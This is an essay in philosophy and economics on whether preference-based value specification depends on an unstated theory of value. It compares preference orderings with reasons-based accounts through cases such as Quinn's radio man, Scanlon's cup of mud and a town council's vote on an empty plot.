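# Preferences, Reasons and the Normative Assumptions Behind Value Specification

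## What a preference records, and the claim that it depends on a theory of value

Value specification is the attempt to write down what people care about in a form that can guide a policy, an index or a machine. A health service needs such a specification when it decides which treatments to pay for, a statistical office when it builds an index of national well-being, and a company when it trains a language model to give answers people will approve of. The usual method in economics and much of computer science is to collect preferences by finding out which of two options people choose, or say they would choose, and to turn the results into a ranking. A rival method is to record people's reasons for valuing what they value.

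Critics argue that nobody can collect preferences, describe them or act on them for someone else's benefit without some theory of what matters, and that people who use preferences ought to state that theory openly. They reject the common view that collecting preferences is neutral because it seems only to report what people want, without taking a view on what is worth wanting. The dispute is older than computing, and most of its arguments come from ethics, decision theory (the study of rational choice) and welfare economics (the branch of economics concerned with whether people are better or worse off).

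### What an ordering contains

A preference ranks one thing above another, such as coffee above tea, whereas a desire has a single object, such as coffee. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a call for joint research on how preferences shift, distinguishes revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what someone chooses, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked.

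Economists and decision theorists usually want a person's separate comparisons to form an ordering, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the two conditions they normally impose. A ≽ B means that the person ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, the person is indifferent between them. The ranking is complete if, for every pair of options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C.

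Real people break both conditions. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and further reflection may not settle it. A stamp collector may prefer stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle and not a ranking. The best-known argument against such cycles goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. If the collector will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better, a dealer can lead her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, leaving her with the same stamp and thirty cents less. The argument needs extra assumptions about how she trades stamps against money, and it is about how she ought to rank things. So even the formal conditions on an ordering rest on a normative defence, though one that puts no limit on what she may care about.

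If a ranking of finitely many options meets both conditions, one can assign a number u to each option so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. This assignment is called a utility function. The numbers represent only the order of the options, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Despite the name, they don't measure pleasure or usefulness.

Ana, Ben and Clara each have a free Saturday and can visit their own mother, work a paid shift or stay at home. All three rank the visit first, the shift second and home third. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent each person's ranking correctly, and so do 100, 7 and 0. Neither the ranking nor the numbers show why each person puts the visit first: Ana enjoys her mother's company, Ben promised to go, and Clara's brother would reproach her if she stayed away.

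The omission does no harm while the options stay the same. But suppose an assistant has to plan the day for them, and each mother calls to say nobody needs to come. Ana still wants to go. Ben is released from his promise and would now rather work. Clara would be grateful for an excuse that satisfied her brother. An assistant that has only the ordering has the same three numbers for each of them, so it can't tell them apart.

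A defender of preferences can reasonably reply that we should rank more finely described options. Ben prefers visiting to working when he has promised to visit, and working to visiting when his mother has released him from the promise. Enough such comparisons would reproduce the effect of Ben's reason on everything he does. But the number of options grows fast, and someone has to think to include promises in the descriptions.

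### How preferences came to look neutral

Before the twentieth century, most economists explained choice by saying that a person preferred X to Y because X gave more pleasure. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure, and argued that social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things. Preference then replaced pleasure as the basic notion.

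Lionel Robbins treated preferences as matters of fact. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) attacked a popular argument for redistribution. According to that argument, people value an extra pound less the more income they have, so a pound matters less to the rich than to the poor, and moving pounds from rich to poor must increase total satisfaction, provided that production does not suffer. Robbins accepted that a person can rank the uses of his own money, but denied that anyone can verify a comparison between two people's satisfactions. If two economists disagree about whether A prefers n to m, they can ask A or watch him. But asking A and B cannot settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, because neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins concluded that such comparisons are "essentially normative".

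Robbins did not want to forbid comparisons of utility between people. He was willing to assume, as a convenience, that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction, but he resented the pretence that science had shown it. Commenting on the economist Roy Harrod in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997, a reprint), he even described the practical implications of their differences as very slender. Economists were slow to accept his position. *Values in Economic Science*, a study of how they received his essay, finds that a vocal part of the profession rejected his strict requirements before 1939, when the "New Welfare Economics" emerged and dropped such comparisons.

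Robbins did not hold that satisfying preferences makes a policy right. He wrote that showing a market meets demand more fully than any alternative does not prove the market desirable: "Equilibrium is just equilibrium." He rejected the view that preference-based policy is neutral, so it is a mistake to cite him in support of it.

In 1938 Paul Samuelson made preferences observable by proposing to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and define preference through choice alone. A shopper who buys basket X when she could have afforded basket Y reveals a preference for X over Y. A consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, then rules out her picking Y over X on another day when she could have either. Most economists did not fully adopt Samuelson's definition, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a psychological reading of preference now dominates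 again. But his method survived. From the start, he wanted to use it to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*. Suppose that she used to buy X but buys Y after prices change, although she could still have afforded X. She now reveals a preference for Y. Concluding that she is better off requires the further assumption that people are better off with what they prefer, which shopping data cannot establish.

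The economist John Harsanyi, who built a version of utilitarianism on preferences, openly defended the addition. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982) he proposed a principle of "preference autonomy", which holds that in deciding what is good or bad for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Álvaro de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, finds this answer disturbing but grants that it remains immensely influential in welfare economics. Part of its appeal is moral, because it seems respectful to let each person judge his own good.

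Harsanyi himself overruled some preferences. He set aside a person's manifest preferences, shown in his behaviour, in favour of his "true" ones, which he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He then excluded true preferences that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, because goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. He had no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate, and admitted in a footnote that one would be a major step forward. His scheme also needs the comparisons between people that Robbins had put outside science. Together, the three economists most responsible for the standing of preferences supply a reason to treat rankings as facts, a way to observe them, and a moral principle for obeying them. That principle makes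 the rankings a guide to action, and it is not neutral.

### Starting from reasons

On a value-as-reasons account, to value something is to see reasons for acting or feeling in certain ways towards it. Someone who values a friendship, for example, sees reason to keep in touch, and to grieve if it ends. These are normative reasons, considerations that count in favour of an act rather than merely explain it. Lack of sleep may explain why Ben snapped at a colleague, but it doesn't count in favour of snapping. A specification of value must then include the considerations themselves, which immediately distinguishes Ana, Ben and Clara. The contrast with preferences is less sharp than it looks, though. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* observes that we rarely accept "because I preferred to" as a reason, and then describes attempts to bring reasons inside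 the preference framework, including one by the philosopher Philip Pettit. On his approach, a ranking of properties, which many states of affairs can share, partly explains a ranking of states of affairs. Someone may prefer a pink living room to a grey one, for instance, because they prefer pink to grey. It is debatable whether a ranking of properties amounts to a reason or is only another, more basic preference.

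### The argument in the footnote

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the case against neutrality briefly, in a footnote. The paper argues that designers should jointly align AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value, and that preferences are too thin a representation for this purpose. Its main text discusses how economists and philosophers try to clean preferences, for instance by excluding choices made under addiction or by asking what someone would want with full information. It argues that the preferences themselves do not settle which conditions disqualify a choice or when information is full. In the footnote, it adds that the trouble begins earlier, when somebody decides what to ask.

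Their argument starts from the infinite number of possible comparisons, which forces anyone who wants to learn a person's values to pick a tiny subset. The problem is much the same when the number is finite. If the three Saturday options are combined with ten yes-or-no circumstances (promise or no promise, mother ill or well), there are 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 options, which make about 4.7 million pairs. Transitivity makes most of these comparisons unnecessary, because some answers imply others, but sorting that many options by pairwise questions still takes around thirty thousand of them. Getting well below that figure requires assuming some structure in the answers, for example that a promise weighs the same whatever the weather. In their main text, Edelman and colleagues allow that preference relations could encode justifications, but only with "impractically large state spaces".

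So somebody must select which questions to ask, and selection, they say, is impossible "without a substantive theory of what values are and how they are structured". Their example is integrity. To find out whether someone values integrity, one asks about particular trade-offs, such as truth-telling against kindness, or keeping a promise under pressure. Only a person who already understands integrity knows that these questions bear on it and that questions about apples and pears do not. Skilled practitioners do find good questions, but on this account they do so by drawing on domain knowledge and philosophical intuition, and so rely on a theory without stating it.

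Edelman and colleagues therefore conclude that the method "inevitably embeds assumptions about what is worth caring about". They name two such assumptions, one about whether individual consumption or collective goods matter and the other about whether measurable outcomes or subjective experiences do. For example, a survey that asks households only about trade-offs between purchases will not reveal a wish for a cleaner river, and one that asks patients only how many days they waited will not show whether anyone listened to them. The conclusion goes further than the premise, since a theory of how values are structured need not include a view on which are worth having. Edelman and colleagues also demand that users of preferences acknowledge their dependence on a theory of value and give up "the fiction that preferences are theory-neutral".

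*Utility Engineering* (2025), which works with preferences throughout, elicits them from language models by describing two states of the world and requiring the answer "A" or "B". It notes that eliciting preferences, from a person or a model, takes careful question design. It also asks each question in both orders and pools the answers, so that a respondent who always picks the first option counts as evenly divided. This method requires choosing the list of outcomes, the wording and the pooling rule. The pooling rule is hardly a theory of what is worth caring about, but the list of outcomes is closer to one, because an outcome missing from it cannot be ranked.

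The footnote contains two claims that need separate defences. The dependence claim is that preferences cannot guide action on someone's behalf without a normative theory, which here means any view, however modest, about what is worth caring about, what counts as a reason or whose judgement settles the matter. The disclosure claim is that those who use preferences should state that theory openly. This does not follow from the dependence claim without a further premise, perhaps that people who must live with a decision should be able to contest its assumptions. A pollster, for example, could accept the dependence claim and still worry that announcing the theory would influence the answers.

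Robbins asked for disclosure ninety years before the footnote, and he did not object to measurement. In the preface to his second edition, of 1935, he defended estimates of national income, so long as economists knew "at each step where we are merely recording facts" and where they were applying conventional measures. Harsanyi largely met the demand for disclosure too, by naming his principle and listing his exclusions, and he still defended preferences. Even if both claims are true, they don't show that reasons make a better specification, because somebody also has to draw up the list of reasons and decide which ones to ask about.

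### Five places where a theory can enter

Suppose a town council owns an empty plot and wants to follow the residents' preferences. It can build a playground, build a car park, or sell the plot and lower the local tax. The council may need a theory of value at five points: when it describes the outcomes, chooses the questions, discards some answers, combines different residents' answers, and gives the result authority.

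Before the council asks anyone for their preferences, it has to describe the outcomes. It must decide, for example, whether a playground it imposes is the same outcome as one that residents voted for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which Erna, a dinner guest, politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices are inconsistent if the options are "an apple" and "nothing", but not if one of them is "the last piece of fruit", so whoever writes the descriptions decides whether politeness can make two outcomes different.

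The council must next choose what to ask. It could ask which use of the plot would suit the resident's own household, or which would be best for the town. A childless driver might answer "car park" to the first and "playground" to the second. If the form has room for only one question, the council's choice of question favours one of those answers before anyone fills it in.

Some replies look suspect because one resident has misread the plan and another wants the car park mainly to annoy the family next door. Harsanyi would correct the first reply and exclude the second, whereas a council that counts every form as it stands gives error and spite the same weight as any other reason. Both policies need a justification that the forms can't provide.

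Nine valid forms remain, and which option wins depends on how the council combines them. Four residents rank the sale first, the playground second and the car park third. Three rank the car park first, then the playground, then the sale. Two rank the playground first, then the car park, then the sale. If the option with the most first places wins, the council chooses the sale, which has four. If the council holds a run-off between the two options with the most first places, the playground's two supporters switch to the car park, which beats the sale by five to four. If the winner must beat each of the other options in a straight vote, the council chooses the playground, which beats the sale by five to four and the car park by six to three.

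If the residents were unanimous, that problem would disappear but the fifth would remain. The fact that they all prefer the playground doesn't establish that the council should build it without a further premise, for example that residents are the best judges of their own good, or that they are entitled to decide about the plot even if they judge badly. Evidence that the residents are making a mistake would count against the first premise but not the second.

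Not every use of preferences passes through all five. A doctor with one patient has nobody to combine.

### Predicting a choice and making one for somebody

The question of authority does not arise when nobody means to act on anyone's behalf. A supermarket that forecasts its wine sales uses preferences as a compact description of buying patterns. It makes assumptions about which bottles to treat as alike and which odd weeks to leave out, but it can test them against next month's sales. It need not care whether its customers drink for enjoyment or from dependence, unless the difference alters what they buy. A doctor who acts for the same customers does have to care, and she cannot learn from sales figures whether a bottle was worth having. The dependence claim is about using preferences to guide action on someone's behalf, so forecasters can accept it without changing how they forecast.

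The two uses also call for different notions of preference. In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people choose out of commitment to traditions, moral ideas and the claims of others, as well as concern for their own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that one cannot tie preference strongly to both choice and welfare. In the case of Ben's Saturday, a notion of preference broad enough to predict that he will visit his mother does not measure how much better off the visit makes him, while a notion that covers only his own welfare may well predict that he will go to work.

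Using a preference to guide action may require only a very small theory of value, far short of a complete ethics such as utilitarianism. "The person's own judgement counts" is such a theory, since it is a view about whose judgement settles the matter, and it is enough to justify a waiter in bringing what the customer ordered. The dependence claim is not trivial, even though so little satisfies it, because different modest rules can lead to different actions. If a smoker reaches for the packet at midnight and resolves at breakfast to give up, the rule that his own judgement counts does not determine which judgement a friend should act on. The rule also does not determine which of its three ways of counting nine forms the council should use.

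## The man who wants to turn on radios: whether wanting something gives a reason

The rule that a person's own judgement counts is useful only when the person has made a judgement. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a preference with no judgement behind it. In "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993), he supposes that he is in a strange state that makes him try to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn asks whether this state gives him even a slight reason to turn on a radio when doing so has no downside, and he answers that it doesn't. The state may explain what he does, "but it does not make the act sensible".

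The radio man always chooses "on" over "off", so an economist watching him would record a consistent preference. A neighbour who loves listening to the radio makes the same choice, and a utility function that assigns 1 to "on" and 0 to "off" can represent both men's preferences. If a ranking justified acting on it merely because someone held it, the radio man's ranking would justify his choices as well as his neighbour's would.

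In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss specify that the man acts intentionally, not by reflex. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, and stay out if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. The question is whether he has any reason to turn on the radios, even a weak one that stronger considerations could outweigh. It is also about what makes sense given what he knows, so it doesn't matter if, unknown to him, the radio is about to announce a flood.

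Quinn doesn't argue for his verdict that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios, but Smithies and Weiss do. Their "reflective access constraint" says that a person has a reason to do something only if it is rational for him to believe, by reflection alone, that he has one. When the radio man reflects, he finds that he doesn't feel like listening, he doesn't enjoy flicking the switch, and nobody else gains from it. The only remaining candidate is the disposition itself, which he could discover only by watching his own behaviour. Even if he knew about it, the fact that he tends to do something would not count in favour of doing it. Reflection therefore gives him no ground for thinking that he has a reason, so by the constraint he has none. Someone who believes that a bare inclination does count a little in favour of acting will reject this argument, so it works better as an explanation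 of Quinn's verdict than as a way to persuade his opponents.

### Whether the radio man wants anything

A defender of preferences may reply that the man doesn't really want the radios on. Whether he does depends on what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory treats desires as dispositions to act. In its more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The radio man meets that condition. He doesn't meet the conditions of several rival theories, which define desiring something as being disposed to take pleasure in it, having it appear good, or tending to keep noticing considerations in its favour. The rival theories also face objections. For instance, rats seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that anything appears good to a rat, as the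 second of these theories requires.

Smithies and Weiss deny that the radio man has a desire. They hold that desires give reasons only because they dispose us to feel attracted to some prospects and averse to others, and he has no such feelings. This view preserves the link between desire and reason, but it creates a problem for anyone who works with revealed preferences, because nobody can tell the radio man from his neighbour from their choices alone. To leave him out of the data, somebody has to decide which feelings or thoughts turn a disposition into a preference worth acting on.

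Critics of preferences want a wider conclusion, that ordinary preferences justify actions only because of the reasons behind them. They can argue that if we take away the music, her enjoyment, her curiosity about the soloist and her dislike of a silent house from the neighbour who turns on her radio to hear a concert, only the radio man's disposition remains. That disposition justifies nothing, so whatever justified her act must be among the things removed. This inference seems sound, but it doesn't show which of those things justified her act. Quinn thought it was the good that people see in what they do, while Smithies and Weiss think it is the feeling of attraction. The two answers differ in the case of someone who feels drawn to the sea and can't say what is good about it.

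A more general argument reaches a similar result without the radios. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, calls it the argument from arbitrariness and thinks it may be the strongest one against the idea that desires provide reasons. Suppose a woman is saving money because she wants a boat, and wants the boat because she wants to sail. When asked why she wants to sail, she says she just does. If that desire is the ultimate source of her reason to save, she can have no reason for the desire, since any such reason would itself be the source. Her reason to save then depends on a desire she has no reason to have. Derek Parfit described theories that accept this as "built on sand". If she answers instead that sailing is exhilarating, she is citing a feature of sailing rather than her desire.

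Her questioner could go on to ask what is so good about exhilaration. At some point the critic of desires also has to stop and say that there is simply reason to want some things. It isn't obvious that this is a better place to stop. One difference is that "I just do" leaves other people nothing to discuss, whereas they can argue with a claim about what there is reason to want, because it can be wrong.

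The dependence claim concerns acting on someone else's behalf, so suppose the radio man is ill in bed and a nurse could reach the switch. If the silent radio torments him, his torment gives her a reason to turn it on. If he would feel nothing either way, it is hard to see what she would be doing for him. She might still comply if he asked, because it is his room and he may decide what happens in it. That is a good reason, but it depends on a view about his authority over the room, not on his disposition to turn on radios.

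### Scanlon's account and the cup of mud

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon explains value in terms of reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, he holds that when we call a thing valuable, we mean that its other properties give people "reasons for behaving in certain ways" towards it. In one of his examples, a holiday resort's pleasantness is a reason to go there or to recommend it, and its being good doesn't add a further reason. Philosophers call this the buck-passing account because it shifts the role of providing reasons from a thing's value to its other properties.

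The account makes a positive claim, that a thing is valuable because there are reasons to respond to it favourably, and a negative claim, that its being valuable is not a further reason. One can accept the positive claim without the negative one. Some philosophers prefer a compromise, on which value does give a reason, but a derivative one that adds no weight to the others. Either way, this matters when drawing up a value specification. If a council lists "the river is clean", "herons nest there" and "the river is valuable", it has listed three items but at most two reasons for looking after the river.

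Scanlon deliberately leaves open what the "certain ways" of behaving are, because a friendship and a piece of music give people reasons to respond in different ways. To understand the value of either, a person has to know how to value it as well as how much. He also thinks that someone who calls a thing valuable claims that others have reason to value it too, whereas a preference for the music implies nothing about anyone else. A person can sincerely claim that the music is valuable and be wrong, but a report of the preference is true as long as the person has it. Scanlon's account does not require numbers, though decision theorists have since built formal models that derive preferences from reasons.

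An example adapted from the philosopher Roger Crisp shows the best-known difficulty with Scanlon's account. An evil demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. The threat looks like an excellent reason to value the mud, so on Scanlon's account the mud should be valuable, but it plainly isn't. The demon could instead threaten to kill anyone who values a great painting. Nobody would then have sufficient reason to value the painting, but it would be as great as before. Philosophers say that the demon supplies the "wrong kind of reason". According to Gertken and Kiesewetter, in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, the distinction first appeared in discussions of buck-passing and has since spread to other debates.

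The problem arises in ordinary cases as well as in thought experiments about demons. Suppose a firm promotes only people who sincerely believe in its mission. Its employees then have a reason to value the mission, and some may come to value it. A researcher who asked for their reasons and recorded every answer would list "I would like to be promoted" alongside "we make safe water filters", though only the second bears on whether the mission is worth valuing.

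One reply is that the threat gives you a reason to want to value the mud, or to make yourself value it, perhaps by hypnosis, but no reason to value it. Parfit gave this reply, but many philosophers find it hard to believe that a threat of death doesn't count in favour of the attitude that would avert it. Some defenders support the reply with a general principle that a consideration is a reason for an attitude only if you could adopt the attitude because of that consideration. Mark Schroeder's example of Nate challenges this principle. Nate loves surprise parties, but only if they really surprise him. If a party is waiting for him next door, that is plausibly a reason for him to want to go there, but he could never want to go for that reason, because learning of the party would spoil it.

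Another proposal is that the right kind of reasons are facts about the thing valued, and the wrong kind are facts about the state of valuing it. But if the demon will kill me unless I admire him, that is a fact about the demon, and it doesn't make him admirable.

McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, avoid these difficulties by explaining value in terms of fittingness, which they treat as basic instead of explaining it by reasons. They hold that for something to be good is for it to be fitting to value, meaning that it merits being valued. The demon's threat may then make it true that you ought to value the mud, even though the mud doesn't merit it. This looks like the best reply available, but some philosophers say they have no independent grasp of what fittingness is, and others say that reasons must explain it in the end. *Beyond Wrong Reasons* offers buck-passers a different defence.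 It disputes that Scanlon's account is a straightforward successor to older theories of fitting attitudes, and argues that the problem arises for buck-passing only to the extent that buck-passing includes such a theory.

The researcher at the water-filter firm can use the fittingness reply only if she judges which answers bear on the merits of the mission. That judgement is normative, much like Harsanyi's decision to exclude preferences that came from spite. So a value-as-reasons account depends on a normative theory at least as much as a preference-based account does. Its advantage is that the judgement is hard to overlook, because the researcher sees the reason about promotion and must decide whether to count it. If she had asked only how strongly employees supported the mission, she would have counted those who wanted promotion together with those who believed in the mission, without noticing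 the difference.

It is also hard to say which responses count as favourable. Protecting something seems to be a way of valuing it, and pondering it does not, but defining the favourable responses as those that valuable things call for makes the account circular. Some philosophers accept the circularity and consider it harmless. Others no longer try to explain value in general and explain only particular qualities, such as being admirable, by the responses that fit them. The difficulty may be mild in practice, since a council can decide that there is reason to protect the river and restore its banks without a general theory of what makes a response favourable.

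### Ways of valuing, and desires that people look down on

Elizabeth Anderson took the variety of responses further than Scanlon did. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argued that people value things in many ways, including love, respect, admiration and use, and that different ways are fitting for different kinds of goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among those who deny that being valuable is simply being desirable. Respect and protection, for example, seem more fitting responses to a person than desire. On Anderson's view, we primarily value people, animals and things, and we care about most states of affairs only because we care about these. A preference ordering instead starts with a ranking of states of affairs.

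Suppose a dealer and a rider each turn down £5,000 for a horse and accept £20,000. The dealer was waiting for a better offer, but the rider loves the animal and sells only because her son needs an operation. She questions the buyer about his stables and asks whether she may visit. An assistant given only the offers each refused and accepted might wrongly seek the highest bidder for the rider's next sale. More questions, such as whether she would take £500 less from a kinder owner, would uncover the difference. But as in the case of integrity, the questions come from somebody who already understands what it is to love a horse.

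Anderson turned this view against cost-benefit analysis. Economists estimate how much people value small reductions in the risk of death partly from the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs. She objected that a man may take such a job because his children depend on him, in which case his wage doesn't show how he values his own life. An economist can answer that a safety regulator with a limited budget needs some figure, because it has to make trade-offs whether or not it names one. This is a fair answer, and Anderson's theory is at its weakest here. It can explain why a number misrepresents what the worker cares about, but it doesn't give the regulator a way to calculate how many hospital beds to give up for a road barrier.

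Charles Taylor's "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) is about how people judge their own desires. Someone who wants to eat and also wants to swim has to choose only because there isn't time for both. Taylor called this weak evaluation, in which a person chooses what he wants more. In strong evaluation, a person judges desires as worthy or base, as when a soldier wants to run away but despises the wish as cowardly. The soldier can't both run and be brave, however much time he has, because being brave in his situation partly means staying.

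Taylor's other example is a man who can't stop eating rich food. The man may consider his cholesterol and the pleasures he will miss if he falls ill, in which case he is still weighing one outcome against another. Or he may think that a person with some dignity would not be controlled by a craving for cake. Then the strength of his craving is no argument for giving in to it. If he gives in five nights a week, a record of his choices will suggest that he prefers eating cake to abstaining, but it won't show that he is ashamed.

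Preference theorists can describe such cases using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires. The man wants the cake and also wants not to want it. Taylor started from Frankfurt's idea but found it insufficient. Another man may want to lose his sweet tooth because his dentist is expensive. He shares the ashamed man's desire not to want cake, but he doesn't judge the craving to be base. An assistant that found both men a free dentist would remove his reason for wanting to lose the craving, but not the ashamed man's.

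People apply judgements of what is worthy and base to manual work, foreign customs and other people's sex lives, so a specification that acted on all such judgements would be worse than one based on what people buy. Taylor thought that strong evaluations are open to challenge, since a person who tries to explain why something is base may find that he no longer believes it. Whoever collects these evaluations must still decide how much challenge they have to withstand. The same decision arises in software for training language models, which has recently used Taylor's contrast between strong and weak evaluations.

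### Putting value first

Maguire, in *The Value-Based Theory of Reasons*, reverses Scanlon's account of value in terms of reasons and explains reasons in terms of value. On his theory, the fact that an act would promote some state of affairs is a reason to do it if, and only if, that state of affairs is valuable, and the more valuable it is, the weightier the reason. The fact that giving $100 to a charity would promote better health among children in sub-Saharan Africa is a reason to give, because their better health is valuable. Unless there is some value in a radio's being on, the radio man has no reason to turn it on, whatever his disposition. Maguire therefore reaches Quinn's verdict without having to decide what a desire is.

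Maguire uses "value" to mean value that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, so a child's drowning is bad whether or not the passer-by cares. His theory can therefore handle a case that is difficult for accounts that explain value by fitting responses. Krister Bykvist imagined a world of happy egrets in which nobody capable of valuing anything ever exists. The birds' pleasure seems good, but it can't be fitting for anyone in that world to value it. Defenders of fitting-attitude accounts reply that it is fitting for us, outside that world, to value the pleasure. Maguire doesn't need this reply, because on his theory value is prior to reasons, which arise when somebody can act.

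Maguire also deals with overlap between reasons. If you wade into a pond to save a child, you will ruin your shoes, and you will lose $90 in footwear. Both facts count against wading in, but their weights shouldn't be added together. Maguire sets apart a class of basic reasons whose weights don't overlap, and treats many of the other things we call reasons as ways of drawing attention to the basic ones. Someone compiling residents' reasons for a playground would need a similar rule to avoid giving a reason extra weight because a resident stated it in several ways.

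Maguire says explicitly that the theory takes no stand on which things are valuable, just as the doctrine of always producing the best outcome takes no stand on which outcomes are good. Anyone using the theory to write a value specification must therefore decide what is valuable before listing a single reason. Scanlon's order postpones that step, since people can agree that a river's clean water is a reason to protect the river without first agreeing on what has value in general. But if they disagreed about the river, they would soon have to discuss that general question.

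### The man who would rather have a monument than a meal

So far the question has been what a person has reason to do, or what would be good for him. In an earlier article, *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) asked what people may claim from one another. He observed that almost any theory of right action needs a standard for comparing a policy's effects on different people. He called a standard subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise.

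Scanlon's example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. By a subjective standard, the monument is more important than the diet because the man ranks it higher. But Scanlon denied that this makes the man's claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat. Few people would feel obliged to help him build it, though most would feel obliged to feed him if he were starving.

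The difficulty arises even with one man, so it is not just the familiar problem of comparing satisfactions between people, as an economist in Robbins's tradition might suspect. The man prefers the monument to the food, but his claim on others for food still seems stronger than his claim for the monument. Measuring his preferences more accurately would not remove this mismatch.

A critic can object that the helpers are being high-handed if they would spend £50 a week on feeding him but won't give him the £50 to buy stone. Scanlon's point is compatible with giving him the money, because it concerns how strong the man's claim is, not whether the help should come as food or money. But the size of the grant then depends on the cost of food, and the man's devotion to his god does not increase it.

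Another reply is that preferences can still yield this result, because people who didn't know what projects they would come to have might all prefer a scheme that guaranteed food to one that subsidised monuments. Perhaps they would, but their preferences would then count because people could agree to the scheme under fair conditions, and "fair" is a normative word. We would also need some theory to explain why the builder, who knows what he wants, should accept a choice made by people who didn't know what they would want.

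Scanlon thought that we do use objective standards, but he found the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular, and he admitted problems in constructing such a standard. The example therefore weakens the case for measuring urgency by preference strength more than it supports an alternative. A health service that relies on the example to rank pain relief above pilgrimages still has to decide how to rank wheelchairs and fertility treatment.

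### Defending the authority of preferences

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier accepted that raw preferences are not an adequate measure of value, and instead identified value with a measure of considered preference. A preference is considered if the person's choices agree with what he says he prefers and if the preference is stable under experience and reflection. He set no limits on what the preference could be for. On this view, value is subjective because it depends on someone preferring the thing, and relative because what is valuable for one person may not be valuable for another.

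Gauthier's test probably excludes the radio man as Quinn describes him. The man turns radios on, but if he says on reflection that he sees nothing to be said for it, his words and his choices don't match. A slightly different man would pass the test if he said he preferred radios to be on, still said so after years of experience, and offered no further reason. On Gauthier's view, having the radio on is valuable to this second man. Quinn could still ask what makes the act sensible, and Gauthier would have to reply that the man's considered preference is the only answer needed.

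Gauthier does without a theory of what is worth wanting, which is an achievement. But he still has a normative theory in the modest sense at issue, because he takes a view on whose judgement counts and how reflective and experienced it must be. That view needs a defence of choosing reflection over impulse and an account of how much experience is enough. He also does not think that preferences alone entitle anyone to help. In his book, moral claims come from a bargain in which rational people divide the gains of cooperation. The monument builder gets no more than his share of the bargain, but the same is true of the hungry, and a person with nothing to contribute has nothing to bargain with. Many readers have counted that against the theory.

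Other philosophers argue directly that desires are the source of reasons. Their best-known arguments go back to Bernard Williams, who held that if there is a reason for someone to act, it must be possible for him to act for that reason, so the reason must be able to help explain what he does. A consideration that would not move him, however carefully he thought about it, could never explain his action. His reasons must therefore be connected in some way to what he already cares about, or would come to care about if he deliberated well. Heathwood, who presents these arguments but resists them, adds another that appeals to people who want ethics to fit into a scientific picture of the world. A normative reason seems to exert a kind of pull, as desires do, whereas the bare fact that an act would increase knowledge seems inert.

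Mark Schroeder develops a careful version of the desire-based theory in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). He begins with Ronnie and Bradley, who have both heard that there will be dancing at tonight's party. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and the obvious explanation is that they want different things. On Schroeder's account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote the object of one of his desires. Ronnie's reason is the fact that there will be dancing, and his desire is the background condition that makes this fact a reason for him.

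The account seems to produce far too many reasons. If you want enough iron in your diet, and your car contains iron, then you have a reason to eat your car. Schroeder accepts this, but says the reason is extremely weak. We don't usually mention reasons that weak, so he thinks our confidence that no such reason exists is poor evidence against it. He also denies that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it, so an obsession doesn't automatically give someone a strong reason. He could likewise say that the radio man has a reason of almost no weight. Or he could deny that the man has a desire, since Schroeder's account of desire requires that certain considerations strike a person as salient.

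The drowning child is a harder case for a desire-based theory. A bystander who has no sympathy with the child, and can't acquire any, still seems to have a reason to save it. Schroeder answers that some reasons are reasons for everyone because any desire would be enough to support them. The main dispute about his book is whether he can show this. If he can't, a desire-based theory gives the unsympathetic bystander no reason to save the child.

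Schroeder's theory does not support preference-based specification. It is a theory of what counts as a reason, so it is normative by definition, and it requires more than a ranking. If the host cancels the dancing, Ronnie's ranking of the party goes out of date, just as Ben's ranking of the visit did when his mother released him. To apply Schroeder's account, an assistant has to know what Ronnie wanted from the party and which facts bore on it, which is most of the information a value-as-reasons account would include.

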